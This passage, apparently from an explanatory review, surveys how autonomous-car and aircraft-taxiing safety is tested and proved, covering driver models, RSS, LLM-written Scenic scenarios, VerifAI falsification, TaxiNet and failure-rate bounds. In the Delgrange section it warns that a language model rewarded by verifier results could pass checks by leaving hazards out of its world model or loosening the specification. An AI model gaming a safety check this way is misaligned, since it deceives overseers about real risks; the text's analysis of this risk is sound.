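Chen and colleagues tried this on an autonomous car changing lanes in front of a human driver, using records from a database of more than 50 million miles of ordinary driving. The car had to avoid a collision, keep within the lanes and finish the manoeuvre in time. At first the search found that the human driver could speed up and block the lane change. After four rounds it found no failure. The researchers then removed the car's collision-avoidance rule and the search found a crash, which showed that the boundary was still loose enough for an unsafe controller to fail.

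The method tightens the model precisely where the system fails, which sounds like cheating. The defence is that no recorded action may fall outside the boundary, and a theorem limits how many future actions will. For the simplest version of the classifier, with $N$ independent observations and $p$ features,

$$\Pr(\text{miss rate} > \epsilon) \le \sum_{j=0}^{p+2}\binom{N}{j}\epsilon^j(1-\epsilon)^{N-j}.$$

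The miss rate is the share of new human actions that the boundary wrongly excludes. In an invented example with ten features and 10,000 observations, the miss rate has about a 0.3 per cent chance of exceeding 1 in 400.

This is a much better justification than an engineer's guess, but it has gaps. Each observation is a snapshot, and a lane change may contain a hundred of them. If 1 in 400 snapshots falls outside the boundary, up to a quarter of lane changes could include one. Successive snapshots of the same driver are also far from independent. The failures used to draw the final boundary depend on the same driving data through the earlier rounds, and the theorem doesn't allow for that dependence. Chen and colleagues suggest splitting the data to fix a similar problem elsewhere in their method, and doing the same would probably help here.

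The final check is a random search, so it doesn't prove that the car is safe, even within the boundary. Where there are no records, the classifier can also exclude a dangerous action that people occasionally take. *A Data-driven, Falsification-based Model of Human Driver Behavior* (2019) uses a similar approach to limit how hard a human driver accelerates. It uses only part of a set of 556 trajectories, and lists more data and a measure of uncertainty among the things still needed.

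### Assumptions about reasonable drivers

Driving records can't show that a car will never be in an accident. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, point out that a car boxed in by others can do nothing to ensure that none of them hits it. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is based on the duty of care in tort law. Under RSS, the car must never cause an accident, and it must be careful enough to make up for the *reasonable* mistakes of other drivers.

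The RSS rules are meant to prevent all accidents if every car obeys them. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to show that cars obeying RSS don't collide in the longitudinal direction, the one that matters when one car follows another. But someone has to decide what counts as reasonable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave some of the model's numbers to be settled with regulators. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) argues that the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

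RSS therefore justifies a narrow set of behaviours by agreement. It also changes the specification $\Phi$, since a crash caused entirely by somebody else no longer counts as a failure. This removes many spurious counterexamples and is a sensible way to decide whether a manufacturer is at fault. But people can still die in accidents the car did not cause. If society judges acceptable risk by the number of deaths, whoever is to blame, somebody still has to estimate how often drivers behave unreasonably.

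The standard IEEE 2846-2022 sets out the minimum assumptions that an automated car should make about other road users. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, explain that these are limits on quantities such as speed and acceleration. The limits should cover reasonably foreseeable behaviour, meaning behaviour that is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". For a car following another, the standard limits only how hard the vehicle in front is assumed to brake. The 8 metres per second squared in the braking example is an assumption of this kind.

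Certad and colleagues took their numbers from almost three hours of drone recordings on a university campus in Aachen, where the speed limit is 50 km/h. They found 328 cases of a car following another vehicle, in which the hardest braking by the vehicle in front was 2.01 metres per second squared. They suggest that designers use such limits to define a car's safety envelope.

That would be dangerous here. If lead cars never braked harder than 2.01 metres per second squared, the automatic brake in the example could stay 2 metres behind with a starting gap of only about 2.4 metres. But an ordinary car can brake about four times as hard, at 8 metres per second squared. If the lead car does so from 50 km/h, the following car needs about 7 metres more than the lead car to stop, so it hits it. Even if the 328 cases were independent, they would show with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than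 about 1 in 110 lead drivers brake harder than the recorded maximum. The grip of the tyres gives a much safer limit on braking than the recordings do.

### When people adapt

Another weakness of models fitted to past behaviour is that the people in the records had not yet encountered the new system. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who become more aggressive around autonomous cars, citing research by Liu and others from 2020. Cutting in front of a human driver is risky because the driver may refuse to make room or may not notice in time. An automatic brake that reliably makes room removes much of that risk, so other drivers can learn to exploit it.

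Suppose that before the brake goes on sale, somebody cuts in sharply on one trip in 1,000, and one in 1,000 of those cut-ins ends in a collision. The risk is then one in a million per trip. If drivers learn that cars with the brake always yield and start cutting in on one trip in 50, the risk rises to 20 in a million, even though the brake works as before.

The behaviour of the car's owner may change too. Suppose the chance of leaving a stretch of road is 1 per cent for an attentive driver and 5 per cent for a distracted one. If the owner is distracted 10 per cent of the time, the overall chance is 1.4 per cent. If the owner comes to trust the car and is distracted 40 per cent of the time, the chance rises to 2.6 per cent. The original estimate can therefore become far too low even if the models of attentive and distracted driving both remain correct.

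Some of these models include reactions within a single encounter. The limits that Chen's group learned depend on the other car's position and speed, and the score in the 2019 work by Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia depends on what the autonomous car does. But the lane-change data came from ordinary traffic, so the limits describe how people react to other human drivers. An update to the car's software can also change how people react. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine a simulator that predicts the accident rate of one driving policy almost perfectly. A new policy might, with a probability of one in 100 million, do something odd that confuses human drivers, and the simulator may not model their confusion.

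Two models from 2025 are still fairly simple. *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* uses data from a user study to model how people change their preferred level of automation during a drive. It uses simple Markov chains as a first step in understanding the data, and more complex models may follow. Such a chain treats a person who had a fright ten minutes ago the same as one who didn't, unless the state records the fright. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* models hazards rather than drivers' choices, but its data is still sparse. Seven of the transitions it lists never occurred in its dataset, and another four occurred between one and four times.

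Adaptation is a good argument for the nondeterminism that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend. If drivers become bolder, they may brake hard more often, but their tyres won't grip any better. A proof that assumes only a physical limit on braking still holds, while one that relies on how often people brake hard may not. The car can also monitor some of its assumptions as it drives. But physical limits don't stop a driver from pulling in one metre ahead, too close for any brake to prevent a collision. To rule that out, the engineer has to rely on how drivers have behaved so far or how they are supposed to behave, and the brake itself may change how they actually behave.

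## Learning or generating the model by machine

Drivers change their habits, so people have to keep revising a hand-written model of them. For an economy or an ecosystem, people may be unable to write even a first version. Dalrymple and colleagues expect machines to do much of this work. They rank the ways of obtaining a world model from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded.

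### The six levels

The examples in the last column are illustrative.

| Level | What the developers have | Example for the automatic brake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No explicit model, only assumptions hidden in the training data and the system's design | A braking network trained on recorded driving |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts the next camera images |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test against models they already have | A learner that proposes reasons why lead cars brake |
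| 3 | Causal models, possibly machine-made, that human experts have fully audited | A scenario program that traffic engineers have checked line by line |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | Equations for the gap, proved from mechanics |
| 5 | No model, because the specification must hold in every possible world | A proof that the controller never applies the throttle and the brake together |

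A proof that the controller never applies the throttle and the brake together, whatever images it receives, does not depend on any facts about roads, but few safety requirements can be proved without such facts.

A "sound abstraction" at Level 4 is an over-approximation of physics. The physical state of the road includes every atom of both cars, while the model's state might contain only the gap between them and their speeds. The model is sound if, for everything that physical law allows to happen next, it allows the corresponding change in the gap and speeds.

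Models built by hand, such as those engineers use for aircraft and car controllers, usually don't meet Dalrymple and colleagues' definitions of Level 4 or Level 5, although their paper says they would reach one of the two. Level 5 uses no model, so a hand-built model can't be on it. Level 4 requires a proof from fundamental physics, but engineers normally take an aircraft's lift and drag from wind-tunnel measurements.

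One of the car models they cite is probably the Scenic program in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). That paper treats such a program as a precisely defined model of the environment, because Scenic's formal semantics determine which distribution over scenes it represents. But a precise model can still be unsound. For example, a program might limit cars to 20 metres per second when a real car can drive at 30. A Scenic program belongs on Level 3 if experts have fully audited it, but otherwise it has no obvious place on the scale.

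Level 4 may be impossible to achieve for a busy road. Physics does not stop a driver from swerving into the next lane, so a model proved from physics alone must allow every swerve that the tyres permit. Such a model raises the same false alarms as a purely nondeterministic one. To rule out these swerves, the modeller needs facts about drivers, which have to come from data.

Dalrymple and colleagues call the derivation from physics very ambitious, mainly because of the computation it would take. They would build the model in layers, much as scientists treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. The specification would also require the system to stay within conditions where the physical theories are known to be accurate. Their suggestion to "model your sensors with Level 5" makes no sense under the definition above, so they seem to use the top level loosely to mean "very rigorous".

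The scale is more useful for identifying what somebody has checked than for ranking methods. The paper puts programs written by language models on Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on the audit. If an engineer and a language model wrote the same eleven lines, a verifier would prove the same things from both.

### From a crash report to a Scenic program

Dalrymple and colleagues think that having language models write the programs could scale, because the machine does most of the work, and that people could probably read the result, because language models learn from code that people wrote. One of their examples is *ScenicNL* (Elmaaroufi, Shanker and colleagues, 2024), by a Berkeley group that includes two of Scenic's designers. The group built a system that turns crash reports into Scenic programs. California requires companies to report every collision involving an autonomous vehicle,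 and the group collected over 500 of these reports from five years.

They found fewer than 30 public examples of Scenic code, so the language models of the time had hardly seen any. When the researchers simply described the language and asked for a program, about 1 per cent of the results were valid. Adding a few examples to the prompt raised this to 11 per cent. ScenicNL splits the job into steps:

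1. Software extracts the text of the report. The language model then plays three crash experts who debate which objects matter. In one collision between a cyclist and a paused autonomous car, one "expert" also listed the car's rear fender and another listed the junction. The final answer kept only the car and the cyclist.
2. The model lists what the report leaves out, such as the weather and the speeds.
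3. The three experts answer these questions. They give a definite value where the report supports one, and a probability distribution where it doesn't.
4. The model writes the program in parts (constants, behaviours, positions). It gets similar programs to imitate, and software blocks some kinds of invalid code as the model writes.
5. The Scenic compiler checks each part. If it finds an error, such as a missing pair of quotation marks around the name of a truck, the model gets the error message and tries again. Software then joins the parts and runs the whole program in the CARLA simulator, with more retries if it crashes.

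The result was a valid program up to 90 per cent of the time, and each took a little under two minutes to generate. People who knew Scenic rated how accurately the programs matched the reports at 4.1 out of 5. They rated only programs for the easy reports, which had a single moving road user, such as a car that runs into a stationary one. Many of the other reports needed a map that CARLA lacked, such as one of a car park, or a manoeuvre that Scenic did not provide ready-made, such as overtaking.

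### Programs that run and programs that match the report

A compiler can detect missing quotation marks in a generated program, but not a car that turns the wrong way. In the ScenicNL results, a large improvement in code validity came with only a small improvement in accuracy. One of the simpler methods, which retrieved similar programs as examples, produced valid code only 1 per cent of the time but scored 3.9 for accuracy. The full pipeline produced valid code 90 per cent of the time and scored 4.1.

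An earlier experiment at Edinburgh ran into the same problem. Miceli-Barone, Lascarides and Innes (2023), in *Dialogue-based generation of self-driving simulation scenarios using Large Language Models*, let a user correct GPT-4's Scenic programs in conversation. One of the authors judged six of the 16 scenarios successful after the first round of conversation and eight after the second. Further rounds added no more successes. GPT-4 could often write code that ran, but it struggled with details such as which way cars and pedestrians were moving relative to each other.

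Part of the difficulty is that a program can match an English description exactly and still not produce the scenario its writer meant. Miceli-Barone and colleagues give the example of a car that "overtakes the car in front". The writer probably assumes that this doesn't happen at a crossroads, but a simulator that picks the location at random may put it there.

Newer models need less help with the syntax. For the near-accident programs in ScenicRules, Chang and colleagues replaced ScenicNL's elaborate prompting with a description of the language and a few examples. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote each program in about 30 seconds, and people typically had to make only minor changes.

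*Chat2Scenic* (Gao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured separately whether generated programs ran and whether they matched their descriptions. The 123 descriptions came from a driving challenge, American crash data and United Nations vehicle regulations. The system first writes the map and weather settings, then the road layout, the car under test, each other road user, and finally the conditions for starting and ending, so each part can refer to the earlier ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, 94 of the 123 programs (76 per cent) ran in the simulator, compared with none without the system's prompting aids.

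A human evaluator then compared the programs that ran with their descriptions, and the average match was also 76 per cent. Gao and colleagues multiply the two figures to get an overall accuracy of 58 per cent. The match is an average over several aspects of the scene, so the overall figure is not the share of programs that are right. The match was 91 per cent for roads and 96 per cent for weather and time of day, but only 58 per cent for moving objects, which matter most for an automatic brake. If the programs that didn't run count as zero, the score for moving objects falls to 44 per cent.

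These results don't show that Chat2Scenic is worse than ScenicNL. The two groups used different descriptions, language models and scoring, and Chat2Scenic does not yet feed simulator errors back to the model.

Another way to avoid bad code is to have ordinary software write it instead of the language model. In *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (Safa, Jiang and Zheng, 2026), GPT-4o mini reads a crash summary, a sketch of the scene and the relevant traffic rules, and fills in a structured form with entries for the weather, the road, the vehicles and the traffic violations. A second prompt tells the model to check every entry against the evidence. Software then converts the form into Scenic, using templates for straight roads, curves and junctions.

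Safa and colleagues compared 50 of these forms with forms written by hand and found 99 per cent agreement. The entries for weather and roads always matched, and those for vehicles and broken rules matched 97 to 98 per cent of the time. Most errors came from ambiguous arrows in police sketches and vague wording in the law. The result is much better than Chat2Scenic's, but the task is easier because the model mostly picks from a list of allowed answers. The form has no entry for speed, so the 99 per cent figure does not cover the accuracy of speeds.

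### Numbers that the reports leave out

When a report contains no speed, the templates use 10 metres per second (36 km/h) and let it vary between 8 and 12 m/s. One case that Safa and colleagues reproduce is a head-on crash on a two-lane road, which happened after one driver reportedly fell asleep. The summary includes no speeds, so the default should apply. That speed looks low for a crash that spun one of the cars through about 170 degrees and after which its driver was flown to a trauma centre.

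ScenicNL gets such numbers by asking the language model for a "reasonable" distribution. For the cyclist's speed, the model returned a normal distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. Scenic measures speed in metres per second, so the mean is about 36 km/h, and only about 2 per cent of the simulated cyclists ride slower than 29 km/h. These speeds are fast for a city street, and the spread is very narrow for a speed that nobody recorded.

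*CrashAgent* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) found this weakness in language models that also read images. The models wrote valid scripts but often chose unreliable numbers. The system therefore leaves the numbers blank and fills them in with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates, looking for values that make the right vehicles collide in the right order and keep the others apart.

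This guarantees a crash like the one in the report, but many sets of numbers produce the same crash. Suppose we know from a report only that a car with an automatic brake hit the car ahead, that the brake reacted after half a second, and that both cars braked equally hard. The gap shrinks by the distance the car travels in that half second. A speed of 20 metres per second with a gap of 9 metres would explain the crash, and so would 30 metres per second with a gap of 14. An engineer using these numbers to recommend a safe following distance would get a different answer from each pair.

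For models of human behaviour, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry had instead recommended that experts fix the model's structure in a mathematical form that a verifier can use. Engineers would then actively gather data to estimate the model's parameters, and include any remaining uncertainty in the verification. The 2014 driving-simulator study roughly followed this procedure.

Active gathering matters most for rare situations. Suppose low sun dazzles the brake's camera in 1 of every 10,000 encounters with a lead car (an invented figure). To see this 300 times, an engineer can record about 3 million ordinary encounters, or she can drive behind a dummy car towards a low sun 300 times. If the brake never fails in those staged trials, she can say with 95 per cent confidence that it fails in fewer than about 1 per cent of dazzled encounters like them. She still needs records from ordinary roads to estimate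 how often dazzle occurs, because the staged trials don't measure that.

Language models could help with the first step of this older procedure. Crash reports describe sleeping drivers, brake failures and skateboarders, and a model given thousands of these reports may generate variables an expert would have missed. The engineer could then measure those variables or give the verifier a wide range for them. The cyclist's speed, for example, might range from 2 to 12 metres per second, and the proof would have to hold for every speed in that range.

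### Learning a distribution over theories

Experts can also get the structure wrong, for example by leaving the sun out of the model. Bengio's proposal, which Dalrymple and colleagues summarise, is to learn the structure from data too, and to keep many candidate theories instead of one. If $T$ is a theory and $D$ the data, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(T \mid D) \propto P(D \mid T)\,P(T).$$

A theory gains probability if it made the data likely, and it starts from a prior probability $P(T)$.

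Two theories might explain why the automatic brake sometimes fails, again with invented figures. Under the first, it fails at random in 1 of 1,000 encounters. Under the second, it fails only in low sun, which occurs in 2 per cent of encounters, and it fails in 1 of 20 of those. Both predict the same overall failure rate. If 3,000 encounters include three failures, all in low sun, each failure is 50 times as likely under the second theory, so together they favour it by a factor of 125,000. The encounters without a failure make little difference. Even someone who had thought the second theory only a thousandth as probable as the first should now consider it over 100 times as probable.

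Bayesian learning suits safety well because a learner that keeps several theories can detect when their predictions conflict. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that many machine-learning methods are confidently wrong in new situations, and that Bayesian learning solves this problem in theory. In practice, exact Bayesian learning usually requires far too much computation. With only ten variables, there are about 4 billion billion ways to draw arrows from causes to effects without a loop, and each of these structures also needs numerical parameters.

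They describe two approximations. One trains a neural network, called a generative flow network, to sample theories in proportion to their probability. The theories can be causal models. The other, sequential Monte Carlo, keeps a population of candidate programs and reweights them as new data comes in, copying the good candidates and dropping the bad ones. Researchers have used methods of this kind to refine a coarse three-dimensional model of a scene. The two can also work together, with the network guiding the Monte Carlo search and the search producing training data for the network.

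Both methods should approach the right answer as computation increases, but an engineer can't tell from this how close the answer is when she has to make a decision. Approximation errors can do the most damage in safety. Suppose that nearly all of the probability is on theories in which the brake causes a crash on 1 trip in 10 million, but another theory, with a probability of 1 in 1,000, has it causing a crash on 1 trip in 1,000. The average risk is then about 1.1 in a million, and the unlikely theory accounts for 91 per cent of it. A learner that draws 500 theories has a 61 per cent chance of missing the unlikely one, in which case it will estimate the risk at 1 in 10 million, about one-eleventh of the actual average.

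Dalrymple and colleagues suggest estimating the network's error by sampling, which helps if the samples come from a source other than the network. If the network never produces a certain theory, more samples from it will not reveal that the theory is missing. No amount of computation can give probability to a theory that the learner's language cannot express.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" places this approach on Level 2, or on Level 4 if the model passes additional checks. The Level 2 test checks whether the learner gives enough credence to human-made models, such as those in the scientific literature. A learner that rejected the standard formula for stopping distance would fail. The test is good at catching gross errors, but it covers only what people already know, and the purpose of using a machine was to go further. The paper also says that learners should favour theories that survive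 translation into ordinary language and back with little loss. Such a theory could be stated in words, though the statement might run to thousands of pages.

### Learned neural simulators

Developers build a neural simulator by training a network on recordings until it can predict what comes next, without using theories. For the automatic brake, the network would take the latest camera images and the brake command, and generate the images that should follow. Because nobody has to write rules about lead cars or wet roads, the simulator can reproduce details that no programmer would bother to specify. This makes it attractive for testing, especially for a system that relies on a camera.

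A model learned or generated by machine may still get the physics wrong. Elmaaroufi and colleagues note that neural radiance fields, a related technique that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from recorded images, can look convincing without being physically accurate and leave out data that a conventional simulator provides. When the system being tested is a brake, a small error in how the simulated car looks may not matter, but it does matter if the car stops in three-quarters of the real distance.

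Better predictions would make such a simulator more useful, but no easier to audit. If something falls off a car on 1 trip in 100,000 and the simulator never shows this, its predictions are still right in this respect on 99.999 per cent of trips, so the omission would barely affect its average accuracy. An auditor can search a scenario program for a rule about falling objects and see that there is none, but a large neural network has no line of code where such a rule would appear. She could run the network for 300,000 simulated trips, in which about three objects should fall, and become suspicious when none does, but only if she had already thought of falling objects.

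A verifier has a similar problem. It can run the simulator many times and count failures, but to prove the brake safe in every situation the simulator can produce, it would have to analyse the network. Even a successful proof would hold only for what the network had learned. This is why Dalrymple and colleagues put trained black-box simulators on Level 1, just above having no model.

### Learned models that a verifier can analyse

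*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes making learned models suitable for verification from the start. The paper is a research agenda, and its evidence comes from earlier work. An AI agent would learn a compact model of its surroundings while learning to act, and a verifier would check that model against the specification throughout training. If the safety margin became too small, the verifier could reject a change in the agent's behaviour or direct the agent to collect more data.

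The method depends on knowing how much the compact model differs from the real environment. If, in every state, the model's probability for any event at the next step is wrong by at most $\epsilon$, then by a standard result its probability for any event over $n$ steps is wrong by at most $n\epsilon$. Small errors can therefore add up over a long run, much as they do in the $(1-\epsilon)^n$ bound.

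It is hard to guarantee that a learned model is accurate in every state. Delgrange imagines a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse and has trained mostly in the main corridor. It finds a shortcut that its model predicts to be safe, because the robot has never seen the forklift trucks there. Suppose the shortcut accounts for 1 in 10,000 steps of the training data and the model is completely wrong about it. The average error is only about 0.0001, but a robot that takes the shortcut on every trip will meet the full error every time. Delgrange notes that existing error estimates often assume a fixed distribution of data or a fully explored environment, and wants estimates that change as the agent's behaviour does. In the example, the verifier should mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has collected enough data there.

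The agenda builds on safe policy improvement, which resembles the older advice about uncertainty. The learner keeps every model consistent with its data and changes its behaviour only if the change would be an improvement under all of them. So far the method has worked mainly with data collected in advance and with environments small enough to list in a table. Delgrange reports that recent work has extended the theory to deep learning but has not produced a practical algorithm that uses the world model to choose actions.

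Delgrange proposes using the language model again for situations the agent has never encountered. It would write a small world model as a program in the input language of a probabilistic verifier such as PRISM, and the verifier would check the program and return counterexamples. The language model would then revise the program, the agent would try a plan based on it, and the new observations would start the next round. This could produce models that are quick to make and can be inspected.

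Delgrange suggests using the verifier's results to train the language model that writes the world model, so that successful verifications raise its reward and counterexamples lower it. This could reward the language model for leaving forklifts out of the world model, since that is the easiest way to pass a safety check. The language model may also revise the specification when circumstances change, for example when something blocks a corridor, which gives it a second way to make the check easier. Delgrange acknowledges that drift in the model or the specification could amplify errors. New observations would eventually correct a missing forklift, but the first might be a collision. A safer design would reward the language model for predicting what happens in the warehouse and leave the specification to people.

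## Testing and proving a system against the model

An engineer with a model of the road can simulate it to look for crashes, or try to prove that none can happen in the model. One simulated crash is enough to show that the brake is unsafe in the model, but many simulations without a crash are much weaker evidence that it is safe, though they are easy to mistake for a proof.

### How VerifAI looks for failures

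Falsification is a guided search through simulated situations for one in which a system violates its specification. *VerifAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presented a toolkit that automates this search. The engineer supplies a simulator, the system's code, a specification and an environment model, usually a Scenic program. VerifAI searches over the quantities in that program, such as speeds, gaps and colours, rather than over the pixels of the camera image, which the simulator generates. Each failure is therefore described in terms an engineer can understand.

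A sampler picks a situation, the simulator runs it, and a monitor gives the run a score. For the automatic brake, the score could be

$$\rho = \min_t\,(\text{gap at time } t) - 2,$$

with the gap in metres. If the gap never falls below 15 metres, the score is 13. If it falls to 2.3 metres, the score is 0.3, and a negative score means that the brake has violated its specification. The first two runs both pass, but the second suggests where to look for a failure.

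Some samplers choose situations without using the score, either at random or from a Halton sequence, a fixed list of points that covers the space evenly. Others use the score to choose the next situation. A cross-entropy sampler, for example, gradually shifts its probabilities towards situations that scored badly. VerifAI records each failure as a row in an "error table", with a column for each quantity that varied. The engineer can look for patterns in the table and use them to generate new training images.

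In one early test with VerifAI, a simulated car had to steer around some traffic cones and a broken-down car. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car was supposed to start changing lanes when they were 15 metres away. VerifAI's search found that the network missed the cones when the broken-down car behind them was orange, so the lane change started too late and the cars collided. Few engineers would have thought to test this, but the search could find it only because someone had let the broken-down car's colour vary.

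### Boeing's taxiing system

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) applied the whole loop to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading angle relative to the centreline, using images from a camera on the right wing. A hand-written controller uses these estimates to steer. Boeing didn't tell the Berkeley researchers which images the network had been trained on, so they had no advance knowledge of its weaknesses.

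Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. To get more varied tests, the researchers let it start up to 8 metres to the side and 30 degrees off course. It then had 10 seconds to get within 1.5 metres of the centreline and had to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. Their Scenic program also varied the position along the runway, the time of day, the clouds and the rain. The flight simulator X-Plane generated the images and simulated the aircraft's motion.

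Random testing was enough to find failures. In more than 4,000 runs, the aircraft met the requirement only 55.2 per cent of the time, and in 9.1 per cent of runs it left the runway.

Plots of the scores against each variable showed that TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning and veered off where another runway crossed and hid the markings. Its performance also jumped up and down on cloudless afternoons, which was harder to explain. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it. When they repeated the test with shadows switched off in the simulator, the jumps disappeared. They also reran the failed runs using the true position and angle in place of the network's estimates. Every run passed, so the network had caused the failures, not the controller.

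The researchers trained three new versions, using as many images as Boeing had used for the original.

| Version of TaxiNet | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Trained on random scenes from the Scenic program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Trained on evenly spread scenes (Halton) | 83% | 0.6% |
| Trained on extra scenes near the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

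The last version did better at the crossing but worse than the other two new versions on the rest of the runway. The researchers also added 20 per cent more images to the first new version's training set. Ordinary images raised its success rate from 82 to 85 per cent, images from the failures that the search had found left it at 82 per cent, and images of the crossing alone lowered it to 73 per cent.

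Fremont and colleagues say that a 14 per cent failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, and add that TaxiNet is a simple prototype that nobody intended to deploy.

### Faster searches

A realistic simulation can take a minute or more. In *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021) sped up the search by running five simulations at once. In half-hour tests on each of seven traffic scenarios in the CARLA driving simulator, this increased the number of completed runs by a factor of 2.7 to 5.

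They also dealt with a weakness of guided search, which is that after finding one kind of crash it tends to keep finding the same kind. Their sampler divides the range of each variable into buckets. After $t$ runs, it gives bucket $j$ the value

$$Q_j = \hat\mu_j + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{T_j}},$$

where $T_j$ is the number of runs that used the bucket and $\hat\mu_j$ is the share of them that failed. The next run uses the bucket with the highest value. After 100 runs, a bucket with 10 failures in 20 runs has a value of about 1.18, while one with no failures in 4 runs has about 1.52. The sampler therefore tries the second, because it knows so little about it.

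The same sampler can look for a run that breaks several requirements at once. In one test, five other cars drove towards a junction, and the car under test had to stay at least 5 metres from each of them. An ordinary cross-entropy search that counted only runs breaking all five requirements found none. The new sampler gave credit for each broken requirement and ranked the requirements by importance. It found a run that broke four requirements when simulations ran one at a time, and one that broke all five when they ran in parallel. Partial credit probably explains the improvement, since a run that comes too close to three cars is a better starting point for the search than one that stays clear of them all.

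### What 3,000 clean runs prove

Suppose the engineer draws 3,000 situations independently from her scenario program, and the automatic brake passes in all of them. If it really fails with probability $p$ per run, the chance of this result is

$$(1-p)^{3000}.$$

This is 5 per cent when $p$ is about 0.1 per cent, and less if $p$ is higher. She can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent. For $n$ clean runs, the bound is roughly $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take 3 million clean runs, or over a year on five simulators at a minute per run.

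The bound holds only for the distribution the program defines. The eleven-line braking program requires drivers to leave a one-second gap. The brake would pass all 3,000 runs with that rule and fail about 245 of them without it.

The bound does not apply to runs chosen by a guided search, because they are not independent draws from the program. Without the one-second rule, the brake would fail in about 99 per cent of runs from a search that has learned to pick speeds above 25 metres per second and gaps below 15 metres, compared with about 8 per cent of random runs. A search can also understate the failure rate if it uses most of its runs on a near miss that never becomes a failure. Viswanadha and colleagues calculate confidence intervals only for their Halton samples, which they treat as approximately random.

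Published failure rates depend on how the test runs were chosen. *A Scenario-Based Platform for Testing Autonomous Vehicle Behavior Prediction Models in Simulation* (Indaheng, Kim and colleagues, 2021) tests a neural network that predicts where other cars will go. Between 2.5 and 51 per cent of runs failed, depending on the scenario, but the sampler was designed to find failures, so these figures don't show how often the network fails in general. The 2019 VerifAI paper reports that a network balancing a pole on a cart failed in 38 of 1,000 runs. It describes the samples as guided in one place and random in another, and the result supports a failure rate of about 4 per cent only if they were random.

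Repeating a test until a batch shows no failures also invalidates the bound. If a brake fails in 0.1 per cent of runs, a batch of 3,000 runs has a 5 per cent chance of showing no failures. An engineer who makes 20 ineffective changes and tests each with a new batch has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one batch with no failures.

The 2024 proposal for guaranteed-safe AI ranks verifiers from 0 to 10, with randomised tests at Level 3 and automated search at Level 4. Ranking search higher makes sense for finding faults, but only the randomised tests give a bound on the failure rate. For strong guarantees, the proposal requires Level 8 or higher, which means a known limit on what the verifier has not yet covered, a sound bound on the probability of failure, or a proof short enough for people to check. The older programme's results on realistic systems such as TaxiNet mostly came from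 falsification, which is well below that level.

### Checking every state of a small model

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) also analysed TaxiNet exhaustively in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*. They point out that VerifAI can find counterexamples but can't provide guarantees. They replaced the camera and the network with a table of how often the network is right, based on 11,108 images. For example, they sorted the aircraft's headings into three groups, which the network recognised 67.5, 95.7 and 51.6 per cent of the time.

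With this table, the whole system becomes a small Markov chain. At each step, the chain draws a reading from the table, applies the controller's response and moves the aircraft. The PRISM verifier can then calculate the probability that the aircraft ever leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35 degrees, across every possible sequence of readings. The network can be any size, because the calculation uses only its table of errors.

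Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images are representative and that conditions don't change. They use confidence intervals because the table's figures are estimates. The network never mistook the second group of headings for the third, so this error has a probability of zero in the simple table. But 2,101 images without the error show only that it happens less than about 0.14 per cent of the time.

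More seriously, the chain treats successive errors as independent once the aircraft's state is fixed. A shadow that causes an error in one image will probably still be there in the next. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) solves part of this problem by making a separate table for each condition. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25 per cent of bright images but only 53.87 per cent of dark ones. A single table built from equal numbers of each would put its accuracy at about 73 per cent, which is too low for bright images and much too high for dark ones.

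For each stretch of time under one condition, their method calculates a vector $b$, the chance of an error from each starting state, and a matrix $A$, which shows where the aircraft is likely to end up if there is no error. Two stretches in a row then have the error vector

$$b_1 + A_1 b_2,$$

so an error can happen in the first stretch, or in the second after a safe first one. Further rules give a bound that holds whatever order the conditions come in, so nobody has to estimate how often it gets dark. An expert still has to list the conditions and collect images for each. If nobody lists the shadow, it disappears into an average again.

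### Proving a brake that uses a camera

To prove something about every image, a verifier needs a mathematical description of the possible images. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Katz, Corso and colleagues trained a neural network to generate the images a taxiing aircraft might see. They joined this generator to the controller, so the verifier had to consider only two numbers for the aircraft's state and a few for variation in the image, instead of the controller's 128 input pixels.

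In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) applied the idea to an emergency braking system in a car approaching a stopped car. They divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells, and tried to prove for each cell that the moving car would stop in time.

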